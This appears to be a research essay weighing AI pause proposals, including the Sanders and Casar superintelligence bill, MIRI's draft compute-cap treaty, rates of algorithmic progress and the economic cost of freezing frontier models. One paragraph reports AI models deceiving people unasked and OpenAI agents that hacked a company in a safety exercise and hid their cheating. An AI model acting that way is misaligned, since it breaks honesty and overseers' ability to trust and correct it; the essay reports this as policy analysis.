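The bill allows more training compute than the MIRI draft. During the pause, an American company could train a new model with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, each of which used several times MIRI's cap. The company would not need permission unless the model fell under the separate ban on superintelligence. It is less clear whether companies could update larger models. If "work on advanced AI" includes post-training, a company could not legally correct a fault in its best model until the pause ended.

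The ban on superintelligence is harder to assess because it depends on capability and its wording varies. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

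Read literally, the summary's definition covers models already on sale. A model only has to match people across a broad range of tasks. Today's leading chatbots translate, summarise, write software and solve mathematical problems better than most adults, which is surely a broad range. One could exclude these models by taking "human" to mean the best specialist in each field, but nothing in the summary requires that.

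The version introduced on 23 September is narrower. Stan reports that it covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. Beating humans in most domains or tasks is harder than matching them in a broad range, but someone still has to decide which humans and which tasks to use for the comparison.

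Suppose a regulator lists 200 cognitive tasks, and a model beats the typical adult on 150 of them, the typical professional on 90 and the leading specialist on 20. The law would ban this model if the standard is the typical adult, but permit it if the standard is the typical professional or the leading specialist. The regulator could also change the result by counting tasks differently. Models will do well if the list treats writing in each programming language as a separate task, but they may do worse if it includes many kinds of negotiation or long-term planning.

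The October 2025 statement on superintelligence avoided most of this by reserving the word for AI that is substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. No model on sale meets that definition as long as people are still better at some tasks. MIRI likewise distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence, which it describes as AI at human level in every cognitive domain. The 3 September wording would have classed systems at or even below that level as superintelligence and banned them.

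The bill's definition of superintelligence covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, and the MIRI draft's definition is similar. Nobody can directly test whether a system has this ability. The MIRI draft therefore treats any unauthorised training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an inspector only has to measure compute. The bill uses a compute threshold for its temporary pause, but reports of its permanent ban don't mention one.

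Accounts conflict on one further provision. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions only as a warning sign that officials should watch for. Any capable chatbot can deceive people, for example when asked to bluff in a game, and some have done so without being asked. Axios reports that OpenAI agents which hacked another company during a safety exercise also tried to hide their cheating. A ban on any system able to deceive would therefore take nearly all leading language models off the market, whereas treating that ability as a warning sign would allow them all to stay while officials monitored them.

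A model that fell under the ban would have to be withdrawn, because the ban covers deployment as well as development. According to the summary of 3 September, the new agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, with no exemption for products already in use. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. A cautious company might withdraw a model that could fall under the ban before any court had decided what the ban's wording meant.

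The sponsors clearly do not intend this. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The department could issue rules that exempt current products, and Congress could fix the definition by specifying the human comparison group and the tests. Cappelletti also notes that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The sponsors' wish to keep some AI systems supports the separability claim, but the bill's wording does not yet protect those systems. Under the broadest reading, it would take away models that millions of people use.

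### Stopping only AI that improves AI

A compute limit stops large biology models as well as large general-purpose ones. Governments could instead ban only the work that many pause supporters fear most, which is building AI that designs and trains its own successors. Developers could then no longer train models to do machine-learning research, design AI chips or write the code for new models, but could still train them to prove theorems, find drugs or search for new materials.

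This design has some advantages for people who want to keep the benefits. Laboratories now spend heavily on automating their own research. If they had to stop, they might move some of that money and computing power to medicine or physics, and those fields could gain for a few years. The companies would also still have products to improve and sell, so they would have less reason to cheat or fight the rule than under a general halt. Over a longer period, the effect on other sciences would probably reverse, because models would improve more slowly in general ability and those sciences would lose the help that stronger models could have given them.

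A limit on what models learn would be much harder to enforce than a limit on the size of training runs. Inspectors can estimate a run's size from the number of chips, how long they run and how much electricity they use. To find out what a model is learning, they would have to examine the data and practice problems that go into every large run, and keep doing so as the developer changed them. Developers could also argue, perhaps sometimes correctly, that exercises in machine-learning research make a model better at biology.

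Programming is the hardest case. Writing software for a hospital's appointment system requires many of the same skills as writing software to train a language model, and programming is one of the main uses of frontier models that companies pay for. Restricting all training in advanced programming would remove much of what the design was meant to save, but allowing it would let developers keep building the skill that automated AI research depends on. Regulators could instead allow models to program but forbid laboratories from using them in their own research. That rule would be easier to write, though someone would have to monitor how laboratories use their own models.

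### How a pause would end

The length of a pause can matter as much as its scope, but diplomats have little experience writing conditions for ending one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of them specified a goal that would end the whole treaty once met. They mostly set time limits, or rules for a country that wants to leave.

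Finke assumes a cap on training compute that governments would raise in steps, and grades several possible conditions for raising it. The grades are Finke's own judgements, and the criteria include how accurately a condition tracks the danger and how easily governments could verify that someone has met it.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare to resume at full speed |
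| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Safe use of weak models is poor evidence about strong ones |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | It needs very unusual cooperation between governments |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Governments and experts may disagree about what is enough |

The most accurate condition in the table is also the hardest to verify. Finke illustrates this with an experiment in which testers tried to make an AI system produce harmful answers. After about 3,000 hours, none had found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Under a treaty that made the first test its condition for resuming development, developers could have restarted based on a result that did not hold up.

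Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would last five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments still could not agree after five years, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances by giving four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

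MIRI expects a much longer halt, potentially of decades. The conditions it suggests for lifting the restrictions include:

- a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that has solved problems successfully for years
- agreement among experts that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
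- a global AI project that proceeds under international monitoring

Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Some people would never end the restrictions. Finke cites Anthony Aguirre, who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, for the view that people should never develop certain levels of AI.

The length of a pause may depend more on what happens when governments disagree than on any of these lists. In the MIRI draft, raising the training cap needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep it in place. If each government independently had a 30 percent chance of being willing to raise the cap in any given year, both would be willing in only 9 percent of years. The average wait would then be about eleven years, compared with a little over three if one government could decide alone. Finke's agreement, by contrast, expires after five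 years unless the parties agree on new terms or an extension, so a single major power that refused could probably end the limits.

The Sanders and Casar bill would end its pause once the department has staff and rules, without requiring a finding that AI has become safe. Hiring the staff and writing the rules could take a year or two under a supportive president. A president who opposed the department could prolong the pause, perhaps unintentionally, by leaving posts empty. Few federal departments fill every post, so Congress would have to define "fully staffed". The ban on superintelligence would remain after the pause ended.

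### How much machine learning stays in use

All three designs would leave nearly all machine learning models alone. Only 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, a tiny number compared with those that banks, factories and phone makers have trained. But that small group includes the leading chatbots, which are what people now mean when they say they use AI.

The designs would have different effects on a hospital that uses a small image classifier to flag suspicious X-rays and a leading language model to draft doctors' notes, and that hopes to buy a much better diagnostic assistant in a few years.

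Under the MIRI draft, the hospital keeps the classifier and can freely replace it with another small one. It also keeps the language model, with modest updates, unless governments decide to control the use of models that strong. The hospital could get the diagnostic assistant if its developer can build it as a specialised system, either within the compute cap or under a medical exemption. If the assistant was going to be the next general-purpose model, the hospital will not get it while the cap lasts.

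The Sanders and Casar bill would again allow the classifier. Whether it would allow the language model depends on how the department and the courts interpret the definition of superintelligence. The pause would delay the new assistant if it needs more than 10²⁵ operations, but the department could approve it afterwards if it falls short of superintelligence.

A pause on self-improving AI alone would let the hospital keep both of its current systems and probably buy the third, the assistant. Its developer would have to convince inspectors that the assistant had not also learned to do AI research, which may be difficult if it is a version of a general-purpose model that programs well.

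## Whether a limit on training can hold without restricting machine-learning research

A training cap limits the number of operations used to train a model, but researchers keep finding ways to do more with each operation. A fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, would permit stronger models every year. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would eventually have to inspect small computers. They could instead restrict the research that makes training more efficient, but then the pause would extend to machine-learning research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes algorithmic progress as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through computing power. Algorithmic progress is also the strongest technical objection to the separability claim.

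### How fast training gets cheaper

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. (He is not the Matthew Barnett who wrote about indefinite pauses.) The range is wide partly because researchers measured different things.

The figure of 3 comes from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), who fitted a statistical model to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year, which people usually round to 3.

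The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. He grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he measured how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach it fell. The median was 16 times a year, and a weighted average came to 57, which he rounded up. Some of the trends rest on only two or three models, and they range from 2 to 30,000 times a year. Scher's overall guess for the following year was 20 times, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

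In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, one critic objected that two of the models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had been trained very inefficiently, which made it easy for later models to match them with less compute. Scher recalculated without them and got a median of 16 again and an average of 44, and the critic withdrew the point. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, and because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, shift some of the compute from training to use. But the critic agreed that 3 was too low for this kind of progress, and forecast that the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year.

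Ho has also raised his estimate of algorithmic progress from 3 times a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, and says these numbers might change from day to day.

Later work has not narrowed the range much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) lists estimates of 3, 3.5 and 10. It also reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 per year.

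Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers can reproduce a capability that someone has already reached. Catch-up is fast partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. Distillation makes an existing capability cheaper, but Ho points out that it gives no access to higher ones. If a pause left existing models in use, people who caught up with them would mostly gain what they could already rent or download. To undermine the pause, they would have to go beyond the best existing model, and the 60-fold figure does not measure how fast they could do that.

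A cap might also slow progress. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency to methods that help more as training runs get bigger. In one comparison, replacing an older design with a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) cut the compute needed by 6.3 times in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and by 26 times in a run thirty times larger. A cap on the size of training runs would prevent developers from getting the larger gains. Cunningham and colleagues report that the same research puts progress at 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year at the frontier.

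This evidence is limited. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10²³. Epoch AI notes that capabilities had recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Companies that could no longer build bigger models would presumably spend more on efficiency.

### What the rates mean for machines nobody inspects

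The MIRI draft leaves 16 H100 chips uninspected, enough to complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week or one of 10²⁴ in two years. The table shows how long better methods would take to shrink two training runs, one at the cap and one for a hypothetical dangerous model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10²⁴ to 10²² | From 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ | From 10²⁷ to 10²² |
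|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 times | 11.4 years | 17.0 years | 28.4 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

If training becomes 3 times as efficient each year, then after 4.2 years the owner of 16 uninspected chips would need only about a week to train a model as strong as any the cap originally allowed. If it becomes 60 times as efficient each year, the owner could do this after 1.1 years. This would not be a disaster in itself, since the drafters expected models of that strength to be harmless.

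The model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP is more worrying. A fixed cap would stop excluding it after a little over six years at the 3-fold rate, or after twenty months at the 60-fold rate. Someone willing to run 16 uninspected chips for a year instead of a week could perform 5 × 10²³ operations, half the cap. At the 3-fold rate, they could start secretly training the dangerous model only about eight months after the cap stopped excluding it.

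Governments could lower the cap on training, and the first few reductions would affect only developers who already need approval. But they would have to lower the limit on uninspected chips too. If that limit fell threefold each year, it would drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that inspectors could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. It describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 chips and likely to be very difficult below 100. Eventually inspectors would be looking for home computers, and the paper calls monitoring those morally undesirable, whether or not it would work.

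Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. That seems too pessimistic if better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3 each year and the cap starts far below the level at which models become dangerous. But nobody knows where that level is, and progress comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A cap could plausibly hold for a few years without research restrictions, but a pause meant to last for decades could not rely on a cap alone.

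### Other ways around a cap

A cap could also fail even if models still need as much total compute. Barnett's first example is distributed training, which splits one run across many sites, each too small for inspectors to check. He suggests that governments could limit the memory of uninspected clusters, allow only smaller clusters, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. He expects the problem to grow because frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods for distributed training.

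Inference scaling means getting better answers by letting a model work for longer. *Beyond Training* (2026) treats this as a different problem from efficient training because it adds capability with no further training. *Efficiency vs Capability* cites an estimate that developers can cut the compute needed for each answer about tenfold by using ten to a hundred times more compute in training. Under a training cap they would do the reverse, keeping the model small and using more compute for each answer. Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of inference might need large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. If so, governments could control inference scaling by supervising data centres, without restricting research.

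They would have no such option against a new method that needed far less computing power than today's. Barnett calls this possibility more speculative, but the MIRI drafters argue that much more efficient methods probably exist, because people learn from far less data than current models do. Barnett rates both new methods and ordinary efficiency gains as almost impossible to reverse. Once an idea is published, a government cannot confiscate it as it could chips.

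### Whom the research restrictions would cover

The MIRI draft treaty restricts research on training general-purpose AI more effectively, training it across scattered sites, and designing or manufacturing better AI chips. If the treaty's technical body banned any of this research outright, member countries would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing it, so the ban could apply to graduate seminars as well as company laboratories.

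To estimate how many people this would affect, the drafters added up the contributors listed for six leading models and got 2,708. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of how many people matter to frontier development.

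Scher lists 28 measures governments could use to check on researchers and their employers, but acknowledges that some may prove undesirable. Governments could interview researchers, place auditors in their workplaces, monitor their work computers and review their papers before publication. This would be a drastic change for a field in which researchers often share their code publicly.

Even so, inspectors would miss a lot. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and researchers need far more chips to find out which, so inspectors could catch them more easily at that stage.

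A ban might work well without catching everyone. Scher informally guesses that it would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, since most people and investors obey the law. Suppose effort fell to 10 percent and the number of doublings in efficiency each year fell in proportion. If efficiency had been tripling every year, it would then grow about 12 percent a year, and the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² would take 42 years instead of 4.2. If it had been growing 60-fold every year, the fall would still take 11 years. This estimate probably overstates the slowdown, because the most productive tenth of researchers achieve more than a tenth of the progress and some of them might carry on in secret. It also leaves out research done by AI.

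### A chip, a robot and a protein

MIRI says the restrictions can be narrow enough to address worries about ordinary machine learning. The draft says that research on drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate models and robots for specific tasks is "permitted and encouraged" if it does not advance general capabilities. Three hypothetical papers show how well the distinction between such research and work that advances general capabilities holds up.

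The draft restricts research on an AI chip that does the same work with half the electricity, whatever the chip is for, because a data centre that uses less power is easier to hide. A hospital running an approved model would miss out on a lower electricity bill. The technical body might only monitor the work and not ban it, but the restriction is still broader than MIRI's answer suggests. It is less clear whether the draft restricts research on software that lets existing chips run models more cheaply. None of the four subjects clearly includes it, but the drafters' commentary lists better inference algorithms among the advances that a research ban would have to cover.

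In the second paper, a laboratory shows that a warehouse robot can learn to grasp boxes with a tenth of the usual practice. MIRI's rule allows robotics for specific tasks, but it might not allow this method, because language models also learn by trial and error during post-training and the method might help them too. The laboratory may not know whether it does until someone tries it on a language model. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, and a reviewer applying the rule that year could easily have approved it as a specific application. Scher acknowledges that predicting the later effects of research is inherently difficult. A cautious reviewer might let the laboratory use its method but not publish it, which would keep the method from other robot makers.

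The third paper presents a model that predicts which drugs will bind to a protein. This is the easiest case, since the draft encourages drug discovery and a model trained only on molecules learns little about anything else. The model's developers could gather new data and train freely up to 10²² FLOP. Above that, they could use only techniques on the approved list, so a new design would have to wait for approval even if nobody thought it dangerous.

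The restrictions can therefore be fairly narrow for people who apply machine learning, but not for people who improve its general methods or its chips. Scher also warns that governments could implement the restrictions badly and damage research they meant to allow, or use them to suppress legitimate work.

### Whether existing models are still safe to leave running

Everything so far assumes that governments need to control only training. Barnett's plan lets people keep running existing models provided none of them is "catastrophically dangerous". He defines that phrase broadly to include any model that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to develop such a model, or be modified to do either.

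If a model that the cap on training was meant to prevent already exists, the cap is no longer enough, because a few chips can run the model. The parameters of the largest public models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Companies make many copies during training, and no government has a way to verify that a rival has deleted them all. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor what people do with models, including on small clusters.

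A model that could do AI research would also make the research restrictions ineffective, because interviews with a few thousand scientists would reveal little if software were doing their work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if such software could keep improving itself, limits on hardware would not prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly.

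Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close this is. They asked when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing power, which is roughly the situation under a cap. It would do so if the product of three numbers exceeded 1:

- how strongly research effort improves efficiency, which they put at about 1
- how strongly a more capable AI adds to research effort
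- how strongly greater efficiency improves the AI's capability, which they put at about 6.5

For the acceleration to sustain itself, each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research more productive by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Based on engineers' reports, the economists estimate that the actual gain is about 9 percent and rising, which is not yet enough.

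This result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The economists assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If efficiency instead improves tenfold a year, as Ho believes, and effort still triples, the first number rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, which is below their estimate of the current figure. Faster growth in effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so effort may well be growing faster than the economists assumed.

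The economists also list more direct measures of how much AI helps. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, the self-reported gain was roughly 4 times. Favaro and Clark of the Anthropic Institute found that each engineer was merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

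These gains are clearly trending upward, but their size is hard to interpret because workers estimated the first two themselves and more code does not necessarily mean better research. In tests of AI research skills, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they solve few of the complex debugging problems.

If these reports are roughly right, current models may be close to meeting Barnett's second criterion, which is giving substantial help in developing a dangerous model. But Anthropic's researchers combine AI with their own expertise and a huge number of chips, and a small group running the same model on 16 chips would gain much less from it. This evidence does not establish that governments must control the use of models already on sale, but it does mean that nobody can still rely on the MIRI drafters' August 2025 view that existing models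 did not obviously seem capable enough to matter. The case for controls would be stronger for any unreleased models that are more capable.

A pause that began now might have to treat released and unreleased models differently. Governments could leave released models in use and require companies to lock away any stronger ones, although they could not be sure that no copies had escaped. They could also require companies to block customers from using released models for AI research. Many companies already screen for prohibited uses, and Scher thinks they could screen for AI research too without much trouble, but would find it very hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening missed nothing.

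When people run a model with public parameters on their own chips, companies cannot screen what they do with it. Scher estimates that the open-source community is perhaps several months behind the frontier. If that gap holds and development continues, anyone will soon be able to download a model as capable as the ones AI companies now use in their own research, and a later pause could not undo its release.

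## The argument that frontier progress cannot be separated from the technology

Even if governments could enforce a training cap without restricting any other research, critics would still object that the cap gives up most of what machine learning has to offer, because nobody has built the most valuable part yet.

The essay that compared a pause to pausing electricity in 1880 puts this objection in terms of growth. Its author starts from the way pause advocates often describe themselves, as people who favour technology and economic growth and make one exception for AI. The author replies that the exception will keep getting larger. Once AI can do the work that people do, it will account for most inventions and most improvements in living standards, so stopping it will be much like stopping technology in general. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, has argued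 along similar lines. The critics' case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the value of a general-purpose technology comes from improvements that engineers make after people start using it.
2. AI that could substitute for human labour would raise economic growth many times over.
3. Today's models cannot do this, and further progress at the frontier is the way to get there.
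4. Stopping the frontier therefore forgoes most of the value.

Choosing 1880 helps the critics because a pause then would have come before nearly all uses of electricity. Edison had only just demonstrated a practical light bulb, and hardly anyone used electricity apart from telegraphs and some arc lamps. AI, by contrast, is already in wide use. But the comparison also depends on how much improvement still lies ahead, which nobody knows about AI today or knew about electricity in 1880.

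### What early versions were worth

Light is a good test of whether most of a technology's value comes later, because a given amount of light is equally useful whether it comes from a candle or a bulb. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much light people got from their fuel and their work, from open fires to modern lamps. The series appears in Our World in Data's *The productivity of labor in producing light* (2018). In 1800 an hour of labour produced fewer than 200 lumen-hours, about what one candle gives in fifteen hours. By 1992 an hour of labour produced more than 8 million.

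Much of the gain came from better lamps. The table uses Nordhaus's estimates of how efficiently each lamp turned energy into light. It shows what share of a later lamp's efficiency people would have had if a government had frozen lamps at an earlier design.

| Frozen design | Lumens per watt | Share of a 1980 bulb's efficiency | Share of a 1992 compact fluorescent lamp's efficiency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
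| Tallow candle, 1800 | 0.08 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Edison's carbon-filament lamp, 1883 | 2.6 | 22% | 4% |
| Tungsten-filament bulb, 1920 | 11.8 | 98% | 17% |

A freeze around 1880, the essay's date, would have forgone nearly four fifths of the efficiency that ordinary bulbs had reached a century later. With a freeze in 1920, most households would have lost almost nothing for sixty years, although offices would have missed the fluorescent tube. Once compact fluorescent lamps were good enough for homes, the 1920 freeze would have forgone more than four fifths of the efficiency available to households.

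Light would have become cheaper even for households that kept Edison's lamp, because power stations became more efficient and wages rose. A freeze on one component does less harm when the others keep improving. The same could be true of a training cap if engineers kept making chips and software cheaper, but MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict better AI chips. Another technology can also replace a frozen one. For example, a freeze on trams would not have prevented the car. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996) mention the shift from electric urban transport to motor transport in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"*.

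Official statistics would have recorded little of the loss. Nordhaus found that conventional price indexes had missed the true change in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century.

Few products have improved as much as light, so it is a favourable example for the critics. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), provides broader evidence. It calculates how much American productivity would have grown if businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, while the machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87 percent of the growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and equipment, rose by about 1.2 percent a year, reaching 2.4 times its 1950 level. Without the new automation, it would have risen by about an eighth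 over the same period.

This estimate is shaky, partly because Jones and Tonetti measured the spread of automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If they assume that an abundance of one task does even less to make up for a shortage of another, the loss falls to at least 57 percent. They report no figure for private business when they halve ChatGPT's rate of automation.

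Their freeze also differs from an AI pause because it lets machines improve but stops businesses from using them for anything new. A training cap would stop the most capable models from improving, but businesses could still use existing ones for new tasks, just as a shop can automate checkout with ten-year-old machines. So the 87 percent counts against a pause only to the extent that automating new tasks requires better models.

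The Jewish World Review column *Data Center Myopathy* gives another reason to think progress cannot wait: developers discover a technology's constraints by releasing one version after another. People would still learn from frozen models, but they would learn less about the models that might come next.

Good evidence supports the premise that successful technologies kept improving after the point at which a government might have frozen them. That evidence does not show whether AI today is closer to Edison's lamp or to the bulb of 1920.

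### Growth when machines can replace workers

In today's economy, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains, since a second tractor is of little use without a second driver. If AI and robots could do everything workers do, machines could operate the other machines, and doubling the number of machines would double output. Economists write this as

Y = B × K

where Y is a year's output, K is the stock of machines (including computers and robots), and B is the output that each unit of machinery yields in a year. If people reinvest a share s of output in new machines and a share d of the machines wears out each year, the stock grows at a rate of sB − d.

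Jones and Tonetti assume that people reinvest 20 percent of output, that 5 percent of machinery wears out each year, and that the initial stock of machinery is worth 2.5 years of output, so B, the annual output per unit of machinery, is 0.4. The growth rate is then 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year, no faster than the world economy grows now. Full automation alone would therefore not produce the growth that critics predict unless people also reinvested much more or the machines kept getting better.

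If B rose by 10 percent a year, roughly the pace Jones and Tonetti estimate for machines in the computer industry, growth would start at about 13 percent and pass 20 percent within seven years, because better machines would produce more output to reinvest. Growth could accelerate further if AI also did the research that improves the machines.

Ten years of growth at 2 percent a year multiplies output by 1.22, and ten years at 20 percent multiplies it by 6.2. If AI could raise growth to 20 percent and a ten-year pause kept it at 2 percent, the world would end the decade with about a fifth of the output it could have had.

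The system in this calculation doesn't exist yet, and it is what pause advocates most want to limit. AI that could replace every worker could also replace the researchers who build AI. Advocates therefore cannot promise that people would keep this growth under a pause, but they can argue that it is worth giving up. One commenter on an earlier version of the electricity essay agreed that a pause would probably slow growth, but said people should accept this if it notably reduced the chance of everyone being killed. This answers the case against pausing but concedes the critics' point that a pause would mean giving up growth.

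### Bottlenecks

Many economists doubt that growth would rise so far so soon. A bakery with unlimited flour still cannot sell more bread than its ovens can bake. Jones and Tonetti call such constraints weak links, and they calculate what would happen if machines did some tasks infinitely well while all other work stayed the same. Output would multiply by

(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where c is the share of the economy's spending that goes to the automated tasks, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

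They estimate that cognitive work, meaning work someone could do remotely on a computer, accounts for about a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, infinite productivity in all such work would raise output by only about a fifth. The result is very sensitive to σ. Output would rise by 50 percent with a σ of 0.5 and more than triple with a σ of 0.75.

Matthew Barnett's essay on indefinite pauses defined advanced AI as a system that can cheaply do nearly all intellectual labour, and cited economic models in which people might become several orders of magnitude richer. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, the same system would make them a fifth richer. Much of the difference arises because the formula holds physical work fixed, whereas a vast supply of cheap AI engineers might soon design robots to do it.

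Jones and Tonetti also simulated an economy in which automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. When they assumed that machines would keep improving at their historical average rate, growth reached only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 were 13 percent higher than they would have been with steady growth. Automation continues in both cases, so this difference isn't an estimate of the income lost to a pause. When they assumed that machines everywhere would improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approached 10 percent by 2040. In both versions, growth explodes only after machines take over the last tasks that need people. If a few percent of tasks always need a person, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at about half a percent a year.

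Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of the model but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will still be rewiring old buildings and running kindergartens for several decades. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth depends on, leaving bottlenecks such as energy. The post also points out that the economists' data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. That is a fair criticism of a forecast based on past trends, but not evidence that capable robots will arrive by 2030.

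Critics of a pause can argue that it would be costly without assuming that AI will cause explosive growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that American growth stayed near 2 percent a year through the arrival of electricity, engines and the internet. He suggests that those inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may be the next to do so. If growth fell to 1 percent without better AI, incomes after thirty years would be about a quarter lower than at 2 percent. That loss is large, but far smaller than the loss of nearly all growth that the electricity essay describes.

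The growth premise therefore depends on AI that could do every essential task, including the physical ones. Such AI could plausibly raise growth many times over, but the evidence does not establish that it is close, and AI that fell slightly short might add much less.

### Whether robots need better models

A pause would forgo much less if today's models were already good enough to transform the economy. One commenter under the electricity essay argued roughly this, writing that current AI has enough general intelligence to replace a fair amount of manual labour and that the remaining problems are expensive but fairly ordinary engineering. According to the commenter, manufacturers have to choose robot designs worth mass-producing, train the robots for particular kinds of work, and perhaps wait for chips that use less energy. The commenter expected robots to replace at least 10 percent of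 manual labour by 2030, even if a pause began by 2027.

Another participant was confident that by 2030, with or without a pause, robots would not have fully taken over a tenth of the physical tasks that American workers did by hand at the start of 2026. They might have accepted a weaker version of the forecast.

The two also disagreed about how a pause would affect robotics. The sceptic, who thought most pause proposals would limit the supply of AI chips, granted that robotics would suffer less than language models, because it is limited mainly by a lack of data on movement and handling objects. But developers generate much of that data by simulating robots on computers, so having fewer chips would slow data collection too.

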